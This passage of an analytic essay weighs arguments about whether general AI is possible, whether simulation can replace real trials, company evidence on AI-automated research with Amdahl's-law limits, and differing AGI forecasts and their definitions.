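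Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved the mathematics impossible. Turing proved that no general method can exist for deciding whether a program will stop, whereas Landgrebe and Smith show at most that no known method works. They cite the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg, who thought the necessary revolution in mathematics would never come. Rapaport objects that hunter-gatherers could not have imagined calculus, and that a textbook on complex systems cited by Landgrebe and Smith describes such systems as "algorithmic".

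Rapaport's better reply is that general AI doesn't need exact predictions. Landgrebe and Smith ask for self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof. Human drivers aren't that reliable, and it would be enough for self-driving cars to have fewer serious accidents overall than they do. Following the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith, Rapaport adds that every model has to leave things out, and that people can act only because their own models do.

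Rapaport misreads the remark about exponential error as a claim about how long a computer would need to calculate a complete model. It more naturally describes growing errors, like those in a weather forecast. The robot waiter is a more direct answer, because exponentially growing errors ruin a forecast that is never corrected but do much less harm to an agent that keeps looking.

One of the book's predictions has also fared badly. Landgrebe and Smith held that nobody could even begin to collect the data to train a network to respond appropriately to any conversation as a whole. Rapaport conceded in 2023 that ChatGPT arguably did so already, and AI has since out-argued champion debaters in text conversations. Rapaport's own view that language models couldn't really plan or revise their beliefs also looks dated, since Astra writes down rules for a new game and corrects them when they fail.

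Rapaport asks, but does not answer, how large the gap between a partial model and the world can be before a system stops working. Insurers can answer this for cars by counting accidents, but nobody has a comparable count for running a country. Landgrebe and Smith's argument is therefore still a reasonable warning about fields where errors grow quickly and feedback comes late, although it fails as a proof of impossibility.

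### Whether simulation can replace real trials

An agent that has to learn a field by trial and error could learn much faster with a good simulator. Isaac King, a reader of Lee's newsletter, argued that the real world, like chess, follows fairly simple deterministic rules (the laws of physics) and differs only in having far more possible moves. DeepMind's AlphaZero mastered chess by playing against itself and learning from the results. In King's view, an AI system could practise almost anything this way inside a simulated world.

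Lee replies in Understanding AI that winning at chess on a computer is winning a real game, but driving a simulated car is a different and probably easier problem than driving a real one. He accepts that simulation can work for simple physical tasks. OpenAI trained a robot hand in simulation, and it could then manipulate a real Rubik's Cube, with some caveats. But by 2021 the self-driving car company Waymo had driven 20 billion simulated miles and 20 million real ones, and its cars still had trouble following a police officer's hand signals. To simulate the officer accurately, Waymo would have to simulate his brain as well as his arms. Lee's description of Waymo is now old, so it is weak evidence of how the company's cars drive today.

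A simulation also needs facts that can't be derived from physics. In Lee's example, China could simulate an invasion of Taiwan, but it would need to know the number of Taiwanese troops and their morale. King's argument fails here because physical laws aren't enough to make a prediction without knowledge of current conditions, just as an astronomer can't predict tomorrow's sky from Newton's laws without knowing where the planets are today. Lee also argues that simulators leave out the failures nobody has thought of. For example, fuel sloshing in a tank can push a rocket off course, but engineers who knew enough to simulate this could design the tank to prevent it.

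That last argument is overstated. A simulator that solves the equations for fluids can produce sloshing that its programmers didn't expect, and engineers use simulators in large part to find such surprises. But a fluid simulator can't reveal that a supplier will send the wrong bolt.

The two sides ended up closer than they began. In a comment under the article on Understanding AI, a reader who appears to be King agrees that even a superintelligence would need outside data, but expects it to build much better simulations than people can. How much better is still an open question. Waymo simulates a thousand miles for each real one, which suggests that a little real data can support a lot of practice. The prospects look worse for social questions, since Park and colleagues' simulated people greatly exaggerated the effects of experiments.

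When a mathematician's program checks a proof or a company trains a small network to test an idea, the trial is real even though it happens on a computer. Much of Lee's objection therefore doesn't apply to AI research, which AI could plausibly automate before nursing or housework.

### Evidence on automated AI research

The best evidence that AI speeds up AI research comes from companies that sell AI. In one test, Anthropic gives each new model code that trains a small network and asks it to make the code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

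Anthropic also let a group of agents run a whole project on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The goal was to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of this gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing. However, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

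Choosing what to do next is harder for AI systems. Anthropic asked models to suggest a next step at 129 points where its researchers had taken an unproductive detour. Another Claude model preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the human's in 64% of cases, up from 51% for the best model five months earlier. But in 127 other cases, where the researcher had made a good choice, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

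OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives similar evidence. It announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were doing 3.1 workdays of work for every human workday. Yet over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention, and agents did very little of the high-level planning. Researchers were also running more experiments than before, but they had much more computing power.

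None of these figures measures how much faster AI itself is improving. Anthropic says its engineers merge eight times as much code per day as in 2024 and that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. OpenAI expects overall progress to be slower than its own measures of activity suggest. Both companies warn about bottlenecks, and Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, a formula from computing. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes faster by a factor of

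1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Suppose AI makes 80% of the work in a laboratory ten times faster, and people do the remaining 20% at their old speed. The laboratory then works about 3.6 times faster, and even infinitely fast AI would make it only 5 times faster. If following patients takes four of the five years needed to develop a drug, doing everything else instantly would make development only 1.25 times faster. Anthropic notes that more intelligence can't reveal what a drug does over decades of use or bring an election forward. Research-first progress could therefore be very fast in software and still leave medicine and politics close to their present speed.

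The stronger claim is that self-improving AI will soon become vastly more intelligent than people. *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), a paper in *Philosophical Studies*, argues that this depends on undersupported assumptions about growth. As a simplified example, suppose the first generation of AI takes 12 months to develop, and each generation doubles the speed of research. If each new generation takes 1.5 times as much work as the last, development takes 12 months, then 9, then 6.75, and even an endless series of generations would be finished within 48 months. If each takes three times as much work, development takes 12 months, then 18, then 27. The companies' data bear on the speed of research, but they don't show how fast the work is getting harder.

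Anthropic's one piece of evidence on actual progress is that the length of tasks AI models can complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. Automated research may partly explain the speedup, but companies have also been spending far more on computing. Anthropic thinks the most likely future is one in which AI does most of the research work and people still choose its direction. It considers a stall unlikely because every ability it measures has followed the trend so far.

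### Forecasts and the abilities they cover

The most quoted forecasts are about different things:

| Forecast | What has to exist | Physical work included? | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, June 2026 | AI that can do tasks that take a person weeks | No, the trend comes from software tasks | 2027, if the trend holds |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | An automated AI researcher under human supervision | No | Target of March 2028 |
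| Forecasting Research Institute, experts, spring 2026 | AI that outperforms top professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | No | Median of 2050, on a condition |
| Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters, spring 2026 | The same | No | Median of 2047, on the same condition |
| 33 superforecasters, 2022 | AGI as Metaculus defines it | Yes | 25% chance by 2048 |

Anthropic's date is an extrapolation. If models could complete 12-hour tasks half the time in March 2026, and that length doubles every four months, it would reach 96 hours, or more than two working weeks, in March 2027. Mythos Preview could complete tasks of at least 16 hours half the time, but only tasks of about 3 hours 80% of the time. At the same rate of doubling, models would reach a given task length with 80% success at least nine months after reaching it with 50% success.

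The Forecasting Research Institute's definition is far more demanding. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the system must be commercially available, cost at most five times as much as human labour, and beat the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Forecasters predicted when most of the expert panel would agree that such a system exists. The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100 and, if it does happen, an even chance of happening by 2050. Multiplying the two gives about a 40% chance by 2050, so the usual summary that "experts expect AGI in 2050" overstates their confidence. The same rough calculation gives about a 20% chance by 2039.

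OpenAI could therefore have its automated researcher in 2028 and the panel could still be right about 2050. Neither definition requires physical ability, so that can't explain the 22-year gap. Social ability may explain part of it, because "every mainly non-physical occupation" includes therapists, negotiators and managers. But the forecast gives a single date for all occupations, so the number of years those jobs add is unknown. The institute's strict performance requirement and its limit on cost also make the forecast date later.

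80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* points out that the Metaculus definition includes robotics, which lags behind, so AI might do remote office jobs or help with science before it qualifies. The definition also omits long projects and original scientific insight, so a system could qualify and still be unable to do most remote jobs. A date for "AGI" in one sense therefore doesn't set an earliest or latest date for AGI in the other.

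LeCun and Anthropic disagree less than they seem to about what language models can do now, since LeCun accepts that these models can program and do mathematics. They disagree mainly about what comes next. Anthropic thinks that robotics could quickly follow automated research, while LeCun thinks that real-world understanding needs a different kind of model. Both could be right, because automated researchers might invent that model.

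Differences in definition also can't explain why people who answer the same question disagree. An earlier report on the institute's panel, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from disagreement between experts and the rest from each expert's own uncertainty. The great majority of the forecasts fell far short of the predictions of AI company leaders.

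The panel has already looked too cautious on one question with a fixed definition. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% success by the end of the year, and the median expert said 3.4 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR, which runs the test, had measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview. The median expert didn't expect eight hours until 2030, and the median superforecaster not until 2028. If the task length doubled every four months from the May figure, it would reach eight hours before the end of 2026. Even at the older rate of doubling every seven months, it would get there in early 2027. The panel may still be right if the trend breaks, or if METR can't measure tasks that long without adding new ones to its test. This disagreement is about the speed of progress in a single field and doesn't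 depend on how AGI is defined.

Forecasters also change their minds often. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines, 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a group of public forecasters who follow AI closely. In 2025 only one of them moved to an earlier date, but everyone who updated between January and April 2026 did so. It links the shifts to whichever companies were leading at the time. A forecast from either year may therefore reflect the latest model releases more than a settled view of the order in which abilities will arrive.
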